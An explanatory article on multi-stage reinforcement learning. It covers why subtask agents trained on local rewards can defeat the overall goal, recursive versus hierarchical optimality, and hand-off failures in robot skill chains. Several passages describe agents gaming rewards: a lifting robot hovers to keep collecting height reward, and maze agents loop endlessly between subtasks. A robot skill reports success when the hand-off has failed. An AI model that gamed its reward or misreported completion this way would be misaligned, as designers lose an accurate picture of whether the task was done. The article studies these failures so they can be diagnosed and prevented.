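# Local rewards in multi-stage tasks: why subtask agents can defeat the overall goal, and how successive agents can be made to cooperate

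## Long tasks, subtasks and the agents that carry them out

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Designers often split a long task into stages and train a separate agent for each, with its own reward. However, an agent can do its own stage well and still spoil the next one. Erskine and Lehnert (2022), in *Developing cooperative policies for multi-stage reinforcement learning tasks*, illustrate this with a robot that has to cut a cake. The robot must grasp a knife, move it above the cake and lower it. An agent that has learned only to grasp knives may pick it up by the blade. This completes the agent's own stage, and would even be the right grip for passing the knife safely to a person, but it leaves the next agent with no good way to cut the cake.

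*ManiSkillFormer* (2026), which presents a system for building long robot tasks out of small skills, describes the same problem in a pouring task. If the robot grasps the object at points on its edge with the gripper vertical, the next skill, Rotate, cannot produce the pouring motion. In both examples, a mistake in one stage causes a failure in another.

### States, rewards and critics

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the basic setup as a loop between an agent and its environment. At each time step the agent observes the state, which for the cake robot might be the positions of the gripper, the knife and the cake. It then chooses an action, such as a small movement of the arm. The environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning means improving that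 rule.

Most of the theory assumes that the environment is a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. In a multi-stage task, an earlier agent can therefore affect later stages only through the state it leaves behind.

An agent that cared only about its next reward would be useless for most purposes, so the quantity it maximises is the return, a sum of all future rewards in which later ones count for less:

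$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and the cake task takes three steps: the robot grasps the knife (reward 1), carries it over the cake (reward 0) and cuts (reward 10). The return is 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.1. If the robot grasped the knife by the blade, it would still receive a reward of 1 for the first step, but the last reward would be 0 and the return would be only 1.

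Discounting greatly reduces the weight of distant rewards. At γ = 0.95, the setting in Erskine and Lehnert's experiments, a reward a hundred steps away is multiplied by about 0.006, compared with about 0.37 at γ = 0.99.

The value function gives the return that an agent can expect from a state if it follows a certain policy from there on. The action-value function, usually written Q(s, a), gives the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The agent has to learn an estimate of this function from experience, and that estimate is called the critic. Each critic is specific to one reward and one policy, so the same grip on a knife can have a high value for passing the knife and a low value for cutting with it.

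Actor-critic methods train a policy (the actor) and a critic side by side. The agent acts, and stores each transition: the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′. To train the critic, the algorithm compares the estimate Q(s, a) with a target made of the reward actually received plus the discounted estimate for what comes next:

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

where π(s′) is the action that the policy would choose in s′. Say the critic currently puts the value of carrying the knife over the cake at 4. The robot does it, receives 0, and finds itself in a state where the critic puts the value of cutting at 10. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the algorithm raises the estimate from 4 towards 9. In this way news of a late reward travels backwards, one step at a time, to the actions that made it possible. The algorithm then adjusts the policy so that it more often picks actions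 to which the critic gives a high value.

Much of the robotics work uses a version called soft actor-critic. *Developing cooperative policies for multi-stage tasks* (Erskine and Lehnert, 2020) describes its two main additions. The policy receives a bonus for keeping some randomness in its choices, which helps it explore, and the algorithm trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because a single critic tends to overestimate. The reward reaches the policy only through the critics, so changing what they estimate, or adding another critic, changes the behavior the agent learns.

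### A chain of agents

A sequential decomposition divides a task into N subtasks that always come in the same order. Each subtask has its own start, stopping condition and reward, called the local reward. In Erskine and Lehnert's formal version, the environment signals at every step which subtask is active and produces N rewards, one per subtask. There are N agents, each with a policy and a critic. Agent n acts while subtask n is active. When the stopping condition is met, agent n halts and agent n + 1 starts from the same state, which may be called agent n's exit state. The overall return measures how well the chain of agents performs and is the discounted sum of reward over the whole task. A greedy agent is one trained only on its local reward.

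Other authors describe the stages as options. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of the field by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), defines an option as a set of states in which it may start, a policy, and a rule giving the probability that it stops in each state. Whether two stages fit together then depends on whether the first option stops in states where the second can start with a decent chance of success.

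In *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz, 2026), a simulated robot arm has to pick up a cube and raise it, and a chain of three agents shares the work.

| Subtask | Stops when | Local reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | the gripper is less than 4 cm from the cube | minus the distance to the cube, plus 1 inside the 4 cm |
| Grasp | both finger pads touch the cube and it has risen more than 5 mm | new progress towards a good grasping pose, 1 for alignment, 10 for a successful grasp, minus 0.02 per step |
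| Lift | the cube is at the target height, finally 10 cm | 500 times any new gain in height while a finger pad touches the cube, 5 for reaching the target |

(The Grasp agent only learns to line the gripper up. A fixed script then closes the fingers and makes the first small lift.)

Writing a local reward is hard even for a single stage. An earlier version of this reward was given for height itself, and the robot learned to hover halfway up and keep collecting it. The words "new progress" and "new gain" are meant to prevent this.

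The Reach agent is rewarded for getting close to the cube, whether or not the grasp that follows will work, and any position within 4 cm of the cube ends its stage. Nouri and colleagues run the finished Reach policy 500 times, save the complete state of the simulator at each success, and train the Grasp agent from starting points drawn at random from those saved states. Grasp therefore learns to cope with the states Reach leaves, but its results have no effect on how Reach is trained. As Erskine and Lehnert argued in 2020, giving each agent its own reward removes the incentive to complete the overall task unless the designer restores it.

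### Managers, workers and teammates

A chain like this differs from the better-known arrangement of a manager and its workers. In feudal reinforcement learning, which Dayan and Hinton proposed in 1993, a higher-level agent sets subgoals, and a lower-level agent earns its reward by reaching them. The manager works with a coarser description of the world and leaves the details to the worker. Many hierarchical systems have a high-level policy that chooses which skill to run next, but a chain with a fixed order leaves nothing to choose. Nouri and colleagues formally include a high-level controller, but in the cube task it only moves from Reach to Grasp to Lift.

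A manager that learns from the reward for the whole task helps with the knife problem only if it has a better skill to pick. Erskine and Lehnert use the knife example to describe a system with a high-level controller. The controller correctly selects a grasp, then a movement to the cake, then a cut. The task still fails because the only grasping skill available picks up the knife by the blade, and the controller can't change how that skill grips.

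In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents typically act in the same environment at the same time. Klissarov and colleagues describe this field as dividing a problem among agents rather than over time. In a chain, only one agent acts at any moment, and within a single run it can influence only the agents that come after it. The grasping agent can make the cutting agent's task easy or impossible, but the cutting agent cannot change the grasp. A later agent can influence an earlier one only through training between runs.

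### Why split a task at all

Designers should sometimes train one agent on the whole task (end-to-end training). The first reason to split the task instead is that splitting can make exploration easier. Suppose a task has three stages, and an untrained agent gets through each stage by luck once in a hundred attempts. If the only reward comes at the end of the task, and luck at one stage is independent of luck at the others, the agent will see that reward about once in a million attempts. If there is a reward at the end of each stage, the first agent will get one to learn from after about a hundred attempts.

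Shorter stages also make the critic's work easier. Erskine and Lehnert point out that a critic for a large task has to give accurate values over a much larger range of states, and needs more data to do so. Their 2022 experiments bear this out, at least in simulated mazes with one agent per room. In a two-room maze a single agent needed more than three times as long as the separate agents to reach a similar success rate, and in mazes of three and four rooms it never learned to get through within three million training steps. (The agents that ignored one another did not hold on to their early success in the two-room maze, however: it declined as each went on improving at its own room.)

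Subtask agents can also be reused. Nouri and colleagues froze their three cube-lifting policies and trained one additional agent, Place, to set the cube on top of another. The extended chain stacked the cubes in about 72% of trials. A single agent trained only to lift would not have provided separate policies to reuse in this way.

On the lifting task, the chain needed about 195,000 training steps and succeeded in 86% of trials, while a single agent needed about 292,000 and succeeded in 91%. The single agent was less dependable, however. One of its fifteen training runs never learned the task in a million steps (the 292,000 figure excludes that run), whereas the worst of the fifteen chains still succeeded in two-thirds of trials. I would not attribute these differences to decomposition alone, because the chain also had the scripted grasp, tighter limits on its movements, and rewards written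 for each stage.

The 91% figure is consistent with theory. Klissarov and colleagues note that a single policy over elementary actions can always represent the best behaviour, while a fixed set of skills may rule it out. In their example, a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors meets a stuck door that needs an odd push and jiggle. The designer hopes to get a good policy sooner, and for long tasks a good policy, rather than the best one, is often all that can be found.

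The hope of reuse depends on what the same authors call modularity, which means that one can use the solution to a subtask without caring how it was solved. This doesn't hold for the knife, because both grips solve the grasping subtask but only one lets the robot cut the cake. What, then, does each agent need to know about the subtasks that follow?

An agent needs to know nothing about later stages if every exit state serves its successor equally well. Otherwise, it needs at least some way to rank its exit states by exit value, the return that the rest of the chain can expect from each state. Information from the immediate successor may be enough, or the consequences may only show several stages later. What the agent needs to know also depends on which kind of optimality is wanted, since policies that are each the best for their own subtask (recursive optimality) need not together earn the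 highest overall return that the decomposition allows (hierarchical optimality).

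## Why the best policy for each subtask may not be best for the whole task

The definitions of recursive and hierarchical optimality come from *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000). MAXQ is a method for learning a task that a programmer has divided into a hierarchy of subtasks. For each subtask, the programmer supplies a rule for when it ends, a set of actions, and a pseudo-reward, used only during training, for each exit state. The actions may be elementary moves or calls to other subtasks. A chain is a simple case, in which the top-level task calls the stages in a fixed order and each stage uses only elementary moves.

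### Three standards for a policy

Let π = {π₀, π₁, …, πₖ} hold one policy for each subtask, with π₀ for the task as a whole, and let V^π(s) be the overall return that these policies can expect from a starting state s. An optimal policy earns the highest expected return of any policy at all, whether or not it respects the division into subtasks. A hierarchically optimal policy earns the highest return among the policies that do respect it. If Π_H is the set of those policies, a hierarchically optimal policy π^H satisfies

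$$V^{\pi^H}(s) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi_H} V^{\pi}(s)$$

Recursive optimality sets a separate standard for each subtask. A set of policies meets it if every πᵢ is the best policy for subtask i, given the policies of the subtasks that i calls. Without discounting, this means that

$$\pi_i \in \arg\max_{\rho}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{T-1} + \tilde{R}_i(s_T) \,\right]$$

where ρ ranges over the possible policies for subtask i, T is the step at which the subtask ends, s_T is the exit state and R̃ᵢ is the pseudo-reward. The sum stops at T. A stage in a chain does not call its successor, so whatever happens after the hand-off can affect πᵢ only if the designer puts it into R̃ᵢ.

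Some later work leaves out that last term. *Algorithms for Batch Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines recursive optimality with the task's ordinary reward alone, so an agent can compare exits only by the reward it collects on the way to them. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, give every subtask an explicit exit reward. It can be the exit state's value to the parent task for options, and zero for subtasks that consist of reaching a goal.

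A hierarchically optimal policy can still be worse than the optimal policy, because the hierarchy may rule out the best behaviour. Dietterich tested MAXQ on a simulated taxi that picks up a passenger at one of four squares on a grid and drives them to another. In one version, the passenger changes the destination with probability 0.3 just after the ride begins. A taxi that must reach the old destination before it can head for the new one loses time, however well it has learned each subtask.

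Liu and Jing measure the same kind of loss in a grid where a random event can push the agent off its route. The best policy that finishes every subtask it starts needs 12 moves on average, while the best policy that may pick a new subtask after every move needs 8. The loss comes from having to finish each subtask, so it would occur even if the agent maximized only the overall return rather than local subtask rewards.

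### The two-room maze

Dietterich uses a maze with two rooms to show how a policy can be recursively but not hierarchically optimal. Two doors connect the rooms. A robot starts somewhere in the left room and has to reach a goal in the right room. It can move north, south or east. Every move succeeds and earns a reward of −1, so the best policy is to take the shortest path.

The programmer divides the task into two subtasks, Exit and then GotoGoal. Exit ends when the robot leaves the left room, and GotoGoal ends when it reaches the goal. Exit has two exit states, one beyond each door. The upper state has an exit value of −2, because the goal is two moves away, and the lower state has an exit value of −6. The programmer treats both doors as equally good ways to leave and sets the pseudo-reward to 0 for each.

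Suppose the robot is in a cell one move from the lower exit state and three moves from the upper one (the distances are only for illustration). An agent trained on Exit alone compares −1 with −3 and takes the lower door. But the robot then needs six moves in the right room, compared with two from the upper door. The total reward for the whole task is therefore −1 − 6 = −7 through the lower door and −3 − 2 = −5 through the upper door, so the robot should have taken the upper door.

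Whether a cell goes wrong depends on how much nearer the lower exit is. Let d_L and d_U be the distances to the lower and upper exit states, and v_L and v_U their exit values. The greedy agent chooses the worse exit whenever

$$0 < d_U - d_L < v_U - v_L$$

In the maze the right-hand side is −2 − (−6) = 4.

| Lower exit is nearer by | Greedy choice | Best choice | Moves lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 moves | either | upper | 0 or 4 |
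| 1 move | lower | upper | 3 |
| 2 moves | lower | upper | 2 |
| 3 moves | lower | upper | 1 |
| 4 moves | lower | either | 0 |
| 5 or more moves | lower | lower | 0 |

The first row shows that a task can have several recursively optimal policies with different overall returns. From a cell equally far from both exits, either door is optimal for Exit, but the whole task takes four more moves through one than through the other. In *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Dietterich makes the agent break ties by a fixed order of actions, so his algorithm settles on a single recursively optimal policy, but that policy may still choose the worse door. Ties like these can be common when the local reward is crude. If a robot receives 1 for any grasp of the knife, and grasping the blade takes as long as grasping the handle, its reward gives it no reason to choose the handle.

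Pseudo-rewards of −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower one correct the policy. From the cell above, the upper door now yields −3 − 2 = −5 and the lower door yields −1 − 6 = −7, so the Exit agent takes the upper door.

The repair depends on the size of the pseudo-rewards as well as their order. Suppose the programmer knows only that the upper door is better, and sets the pseudo-rewards to 0 for the upper door and −100 for the lower. A robot one move from the lower door and nine from the upper would then walk to the upper door and take 11 moves in total, when going through the lower door would have taken 7.

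To get the sizes of the rewards right, the programmer more or less has to know the value of every exit under the best policy, which is much of what the robot was supposed to learn. Dietterich describes an earlier method by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses for these values, solves the subtasks, replaces the guesses with the resulting values, and repeats. It converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but because it has to solve the subtasks repeatedly, it is not always faster than learning the undivided task.

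### What the loss depends on

The argument behind the maze has three premises:

1. The agent can finish its subtask in more than one exit state.
2. Those exit states differ in value to the rest of the chain.
3. The agent's local reward, including any pseudo-reward, does not reflect the difference.

If all three hold, the best policy for the subtask may lead to the wrong exit. But if the robot always started next to the upper door, the greedy agent would choose correctly by luck, and nobody would notice that its reward was wrong until the starting position changed.

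The problem disappears if any one of the premises is false. Dietterich thinks earlier researchers missed it because each subtask they studied had only one terminal state, which made the first premise false. A later section covers such harmless cases in general. Designers usually have the most control over the third premise, and the pseudo-rewards of −2 and −6 work by making it false.

More training does not help. Dietterich proves that, under standard conditions on exploration and learning rates, his algorithm converges with probability 1 to a recursively optimal policy. In the maze, a fully trained Exit agent therefore takes the wrong door from every cell in the middle rows of the table, whereas a partly trained agent might occasionally take the right one.

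Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, locate the missing information by splitting the value of an action into three parts:

$$Q = Q_r + Q_c + Q_e$$

Q_r is the expected reward while the action is under way, Q_c is the expected reward from then until the current subtask ends, and Q_e is the expected reward after that. In the cell discussed above, a move towards the lower door has Q_r = −1, Q_c = 0 and Q_e = −6, for a total of −7. A move towards the upper door has Q_r = −1, Q_c = −2 and Q_e = −2, for a total of −5. Apart from any pseudo-reward the programmer supplies, MAXQ counts only Q_r and Q_c, which gives −1 for the lower door and −3 for the upper door.

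The local rewards alone don't limit how much worse the overall result can be. Suppose the lower door leads to a longer detour, so that its exit value falls from −6 to −100. The Exit agent still compares −1 with −3, because nothing in its own room has changed, and still takes the lower door. The robot now needs 101 moves, though 5 would be enough. In general, if the lower exit is worth −v, the robot makes v − 4 more moves than necessary from this cell, and v can be arbitrarily large.

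The number of affected cells also grows, until every cell nearer to the lower door is affected. If the lower door leads to a dead end, the robot never reaches the goal. Holding a knife by the blade is a similar dead end, because no policy for the cutting stage can make up for it.

Discounting limits how low the return can fall. With a reward of −1 per move and γ = 0.95, the return cannot be lower than −1/(1 − 0.95) = −20. The robot remains stuck despite this limit.

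The loss can also be small. Marthi and colleagues ran a taxi experiment on a six-by-six grid with two waiting passengers, who differ in how generously they pay. After each ride the taxi stays where it dropped the passenger, so the choice of passenger affects how far it must drive for the next one. A learner that ignored Q_e was too willing to take generous passengers to remote places, but its policy was only slightly worse than the best. The exits differed in value, but a taxi in a remote corner could drive back.

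### Agents that never finish

The second failure Dietterich describes comes from the stopping rule. Suppose the robot in the maze can also move west, and the programmer ends the right-hand subtask when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. This rule seems reasonable because the left-hand subtask also ends when the robot leaves its room.

The agent for the right-hand room now heads for the goal or one of the two doors, whichever is nearest. A robot that has just entered through the upper door is two moves from the goal but only one move from the door behind it, so it steps back into the left room, which completes the agent's subtask. The Exit agent then takes over and steps east through the same door, which completes its subtask too. The robot repeats these two moves forever.

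Dietterich notes that this happens from every cell except a few near the goal. Each agent follows the best policy for its own subtask and succeeds every time it acts, but the overall return falls by 2 with every round trip. The loop can occur because the robot's position determines which subtask is active, so a finished subtask can start again. In a chain of subtasks that only moves forwards, the same stopping rule would end the task with the robot back in the left room.

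The remedy is to distinguish ending a subtask from succeeding at it. In his experiments, Dietterich gave a pseudo-reward of 0 to exit states that met the subtask's goal and a large fixed penalty, such as −100, to all others. At the upper door, walking to the goal then yields −2 and leaving the room yields −101, so the agent walks to the goal. This two-level scheme worked well on the problems he tried. But it would not have corrected the choice of door in the left room, because both doors meet the goal of leaving and would have received 0.

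Mistakes of this kind are easy to make. Dietterich also built a hierarchy for a large maze of hallways and intersections, which Parr had used to test a different method. One subtask was to leave the current hallway. Dietterich had to specify that the robot must come out at the intersection it was heading for, because otherwise it would have learned to step back to the intersection it had just left. Parr's method did not need this precaution because it learns the choices inside a subtask from their effect on the whole task, and a step backwards doesn't bring the robot closer to the end of the maze.

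### The case for accepting recursive optimality

Dietterich aimed for recursively optimal policies even though he knew they may be much worse than hierarchically optimal ones. His main reason was that they allow an agent to learn a subtask without knowing anything about the larger task around it.

Suppose that the goal in the two-room maze can be anywhere in the right room. The best way to leave the left room then depends on where the goal is. If the goal is near the top the robot should favour the upper door, and if it is near the bottom it should favour the lower one. A hierarchically optimal Exit agent therefore needs to know the goal's position, and has to learn a different set of values for each one. An Exit agent with a pseudo-reward of 0 at both doors needs to know only where the robot is. The policy it learns is a compromise that may not be quite right for any particular goal, but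 the designer can use it for all of them. (Whether one should train an agent this way when its future successors are unknown is the subject of a later section.)

Leaving out variables can greatly reduce the number of values a learner must store. In Dietterich's basic taxi task, the taxi can be on any of 25 squares, the passenger in any of five places (the four marked squares or the taxi), and the destination at any of four squares, which makes 500 states. Ordinary Q-learning, which uses no hierarchy, stores a value for each of six actions in each state, or 3,000 values. MAXQ without any simplification needs 14,000, because every subtask keeps its own values.

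A taxi driving to a given square can ignore where the passenger is and where they want to go. This cuts the number of values needed for the driving subtask from 8,000 to 400 (25 squares × 4 targets × 4 directions). Similar cuts in the other subtasks bring the total for the whole hierarchy down to 632. The driving subtask is also the same whether the taxi is fetching a passenger or delivering one, so the agent learns it once and uses it for both.

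These savings sped up learning. In the version with the fickle passenger, MAXQ without simplification learned more slowly than ordinary Q-learning. With simplification, after about 40,000 steps, MAXQ reached the best performance that the hierarchy allows. Ordinary Q-learning took roughly twice as long to reach that level, but then surpassed it because it could respond as soon as the passenger changed their mind.

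The taxi task makes recursive optimality look better than it is. MAXQ trained each subtask separately and still learned a policy as good as any the hierarchy permits. Separate training risked little here because a subtask such as driving to a given square can succeed in only one place, which leaves the agent no choice between good exits and bad ones.

The maze of hallways is a harder test because it has no irrelevant variables to leave out. MAXQ needed 52,043 values there, compared with fewer than 16,704 for ordinary Q-learning, but it still learned about ten times faster, so leaving out variables cannot be the only advantage of a hierarchy. However, Dietterich wrote a policy for this maze by hand that used the context to decide what to do within each subtask, and he was sure that it was better than the best recursively optimal policy.

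*Policy-contingent abstraction for robust robot control* (2012), which presents a hierarchical method for controlling robots, describes the same trade-off. It notes that tracking context is key when a subtask has several goal states, but that recursive optimality generally scales better to large problems.

*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) points out that, as a compromise, MAXQ allows a designer to restore hierarchical optimality for selected subtasks by giving them the relevant facts about the state as parameters. For Exit, the parameter could be the position of the goal, with a suitable pair of pseudo-rewards for each position. The agent would then choose the right door, but it would have to learn a separate policy for every position, and the designer would have to find the pseudo-rewards.

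Marthi and colleagues argue that designers can often account for exit values without using many resources to represent them. In their method, a parent task passes its child a value for each exit state when it calls the child. The child needs to consider only variables that matter to the parent and that the child can affect. In their example, a taxi driver who owns shares can ignore the stock market when deciding which way to turn, even though share prices affect his future income, because his turns don't change them.

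To test this, they added a traffic variable that determined future tolls but that the choice of passenger could not affect. A learner that tracked traffic as part of the exit state had trouble learning to choose passengers reliably, while one that left it out learned as quickly as it had in the simpler task without traffic. The method only works if someone knows in advance which variables a subtask can affect. Marthi and colleagues also describe a case, with both changing traffic and dangerous cliffs, in which they see no way to keep the description both exact and small.

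Dietterich advised starting with context-free subtasks and relaxing them where necessary. To find those places, he suggested measuring how much the exit value varies among the states that a simplified description treats as one. If it varies a lot, the description leaves out something that matters to the rest of the task. For the cake robot, a description that records only whether the knife is in the gripper would fail this test, because it treats holding the knife by the handle and holding it by the blade as the same exit state.

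## How greedy agents fail at the hand-off and how the failure shows

When a chain of agents fails just after a hand-off, greed is only one possible cause. At least four different faults produce the same visible result, in which the first agent reports success and the second fails.

1. Wrong exit: the agent finishes in a state from which the rest of the task is impossible or needlessly costly, like the robot that takes the lower door in Dietterich's maze.
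2. Wrong manner: the agent reaches the right place in an unsuitable way, like the robot that holds the knife by the blade.
3. Unfamiliar start: the agent leaves a perfectly workable state, but the successor never practised from states like it.
4. Bad local reward: the agent collects its reward without properly doing its own subtask.

An agent is greedy in the strict sense when it does its own subtask well at the expense of later ones. Only a wrong exit or a wrong manner fits this definition.

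*DeepInsight II* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case of wrong manner. Its robot finds a visitor, greets them and later presents a car. The navigation module stopped as soon as the robot was in the right position, whichever way it faced, but the greeting module needed it to face the visitor. Eight of ten attempts at this hand-off failed until the researchers added the robot's heading to the stopping condition.

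Wrong manner and bad local reward can usefully be distinguished by whether the result would satisfy someone who wanted only that subtask, even though one could call any reward or stopping rule that ignores heading a bad one. A knife held by the blade passes this test, because the grip suits handing the knife over. The hovering robot that Nouri and colleagues describe fails because it never lifted the cube to its target.

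*LodeStar* (Wan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a hand-off failure as a case where one skill ends in a state from which the next cannot succeed. This definition covers wrong exits, wrong manners and unfamiliar starts. It leaves open whether the designer should change where the first skill ends or widen the range of states the second can handle.

### When a better successor could have coped

Suppose an agent leaves its successor in an awkward state and the successor fails, though a better-trained one would have succeeded. Was the first agent greedy, or was the successor poorly trained?

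Both can be true, and it is possible to say how much of the loss belongs to each. Let v(e) be the return that the present successors earn from exit state e, and v\*(e) the return that the best possible successors would earn from it. Let b be the best exit the agent could have chosen, and suppose that e and b cost the agent the same to reach. The loss from using e is then

$$v^*(b) - v(e) = \underbrace{[v^*(b) - v^*(e)]}_{\text{worse exit}} + \underbrace{[v^*(e) - v(e)]}_{\text{successor's shortfall}}$$

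In the two-room maze, the best policy needs two moves from the upper door to reach the goal and six from the lower one. An agent for the right-hand room that has practised only from the upper door might take 15 moves from the lower one (an invented figure). If the robot could have reached either door in the same number of moves, taking the lower one wastes 13 moves. Training the right-hand agent to start from the lower door can save nine of these, but saving the other four requires the robot to use the upper door.

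If the worse-exit term is zero, the first agent did nothing wrong, however badly its successor does. (The successor's shortfall also includes plain incompetence, which would show from familiar start states as well.)

Even the "best possible successor" is limited to the actions the robot has. Li and colleagues' robot corrects its position in steps of 0.20 m. It can greet the visitor from anywhere in a band 0.40 m wide, which is 0.20 m more than one step. But it can present the car only from a band 0.30 m wide, which leaves a margin of 0.10 m, about as large as the robot's error in carrying out a step.

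| Corrective steps allowed | Robot ready to greet | Robot ready to present the car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 of 20 | 6 of 15 |
| 1 | 16 of 20 | 11 of 15 |
| 5 | 17 of 20 | 13 of 15 |

If a band were narrower than one step, no policy could reliably stop the robot inside it. The designer would then have to shorten the robot's steps or make the earlier agent stop in a better place.

### Household skills that work alone and fail together

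Many recent robots use vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested simulated household tasks in which a planning program strings together skills performed by these models. They say a semantic hand-off failure occurs when a skill seems complete but leaves the robot, the objects or the camera views in a state from which the next skill cannot start.

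The researchers trained the skills on recordings of people operating the robot, cut into single steps such as moving to an object or picking it up. To test a skill alone, they restored the simulator to the moment when a person had begun that step. In the chained test, each skill started from wherever the previous one had stopped. Every 200 simulator steps, a separate model judged from the camera images whether the skill was complete. The planner could then go on, try again or change its plan. Both tests used the same trained skills and task instances.

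When tested alone, the skills succeeded in 90 of 104 attempts, or 87%. The robot opened doors in 7 of 7 attempts and picked up objects in 28 of 29, but moved to an object in only 27 of 35. In the chained test, the robot attempted each of ten tasks three times. It completed on average only 19.5% of the steps in the reference plans and almost never completed a whole task.

Long plans often fail even when nothing is wrong at the hand-offs, so some of this gap is just chance failures accumulating over many steps. If every step succeeded 87% of the time and the first failure ended the run, a robot would complete about 44% of a twelve-step plan on average. If every step were as unreliable as moving to an object, it would complete about 27%. In the study, completion on the three twelve-step tasks was 22%, 8% and 0%, even though the planner was allowed to retry. The calculation is rough because each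 task needs its own mix of skills, but chance failures do not seem to explain the whole gap.

In one representative run of each task, Rui and colleagues sorted 130 failed attempts by what went wrong:

| What went wrong | Failed attempts |
|---|---|
| The robot reached the object, but the grasp did not close or hold | 31 |
| It reached a handle, switch or button but did not work it | 15 |
| It put an object in the wrong position | 12 |
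| The target was out of view, or the robot chose the wrong object | 37 |
| Navigation stopped beyond arm's reach of the target | 35 |

These labels describe symptoms, which can have several causes. A grasp may fail to close because the robot approached from a bad side, because the camera view was unlike those in training, or because the object is hard to hold. Rui and colleagues think unfamiliar start states are the most common cause, since the same skills work from the demonstrators' states. The way the skills were made supports this view. People who perform a whole task usually end each step in a way that suits the next. A skill that copies them should inherit some of this, but an agent that maximises a local reward has no such example to follow.

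The researchers also changed one hand-off while keeping the tasks and skills fixed. Navigation had counted as complete when the robot reached the target's general area, but they now required the target to be within arm's reach. Navigation attempts rose from 74 to 99, and failures attributed to stopping too far away rose from 23 to 35, because the stricter check caught cases that the looser one had passed. The robot completed one task out of ten, turning on a radio, up from none. So the loose stopping rule had spoiled some hand-offs, but correcting it left most of the failures in place.

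The samples are small. A skill that works two times in three would still succeed in all seven attempts about 6% of the time. The two tests also measured success differently. A model with human review scored the isolated skills, while one person scored the chained runs from video. In a blind check, two of the researchers confirmed 20 of 21 failures reported by the model, but did not check the causes it gave.

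### The same subtasks alone and in sequence

CALVIN is a widely used simulated test in which a robot arm carries out chains of five tabletop instructions, such as opening a drawer or turning on a light. The objects stay where the previous subtask left them, and the first failure ends the chain (*RoboSeed*, 2026).

The share of chains that complete all five subtasks is always lower than the success rate of a single subtask. *CounterAlign* (2026) points out that even when each subtask succeeds about 90% of the time, the probabilities multiply, so the chance of completing all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Finding a problem at the hand-offs therefore requires the in-chain success rate, which is the share of subtasks that succeed among those the robot reaches. If the hand-offs do no harm and the subtasks are equally hard, this rate should stay level along the chain.

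*Long-VLA* (2025) and *EmbodiedSkills* (2026) both report how many chains complete each stage, and dividing each figure by the one before it gives the in-chain rates. The numbers below are for each paper's baseline policy, without the researchers' improvements.

| Position in the chain | Baseline in *Long-VLA* | Baseline in *EmbodiedSkills* |
|---|---|---|
| First | 93.3% | 99.5% |
| Second | 88.3% | 96.7% |
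| Third | 87.3% | 95.3% |
| Fourth | 84.7% | 94.2% |
| Fifth | 83.9% | 89.2% |
| All five | 51.1% | 77.1% |
| All five, if every rate matched the first | 70.7% | 97.5% |

The in-chain success rate falls at every position for both policies. If the stronger policy kept its initial success rate throughout, it would fail on only 2.5% of chains, but it actually fails on almost 23%.

However, the subtasks may not be equally hard. *Think Proprioceptively* (2026) examines another policy's failures on CALVIN and finds them concentrated in a few subtasks that need careful contact or placement. One of these, lifting a block out of the drawer, succeeded 78.6% of the time. If such subtasks come up more often late in the chain, that alone would make the success rate fall.

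*Long-VLA* therefore includes a more direct comparison. The researchers ran the same policy on individual subtasks in two ways. Independent runs began from a state within the range covered by the training data, while continuous runs began from wherever the earlier subtasks had left the robot and the objects. The success rate on the same subtask was lower in the continuous runs, so a harder mix of subtasks cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers blame a mismatch between the states the policy trained on and those it encounters in a chain, for example in the position of the arm.

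The comparison shows that start states matter, but in the continuous runs the previous subtask could have left a bad state as well as an unfamiliar one. An experiment on a real robot arm helps to separate these two causes. After the robot had put a block into a bowl, the researchers moved the next block, changed the lighting and added distracting objects. The baseline policy's success on the next step fell by about 50%, but a version trained with *Long-VLA*'s method still succeeded about 80% of the time, so the step was still possible. The drop came from an unfamiliar start that the researchers had created, not from greed in the previous subtask.

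### Finding the cause

The diagnosis begins with two success rates for each agent. Let pₙ be agent n's standalone success rate, measured from curated start states, which the designer has chosen as good places to begin. Let qₙ be its in-chain success rate, measured from its predecessor's actual exit states. The whole chain then succeeds with probability

$$P(\text{chain succeeds}) = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_N$$

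This holds exactly, even if failures at different stages are related, because each qₙ counts only the runs that got as far as stage n. The product of the standalone rates, by contrast, only predicts how well the chain would do if every agent could start from a curated state. A designer can then look for the cause in five steps:

1. Check by some independent means, such as watching videos, that each agent's reported successes are real. If they aren't, its local reward or stopping rule is at fault.
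2. Compare pₙ with qₙ at each stage. If pₙ is already low, the agent is weak at its own subtask. If pₙ is high and qₙ is much lower, something is wrong with the states it starts from.
3. Run the chain up to the weak stage, replace the actual state with a curated one, and let the chain continue. If this restores performance, the fault lies in the exit states. Repeating the swap at earlier hand-offs shows where the fault first enters.
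4. Undo the swap, leave the predecessor as it is, and retrain only the successor on the actual exit states. If the chain recovers, those states were merely unfamiliar.
5. If it does not recover, change the predecessor so that it finishes in better states. If this restores performance, the predecessor was greedy.

The independent check matters because agents on both sides of a broken hand-off can report success. This happened in six of the ten failures that Li and colleagues recorded in 20 simulated runs of their greeting task.

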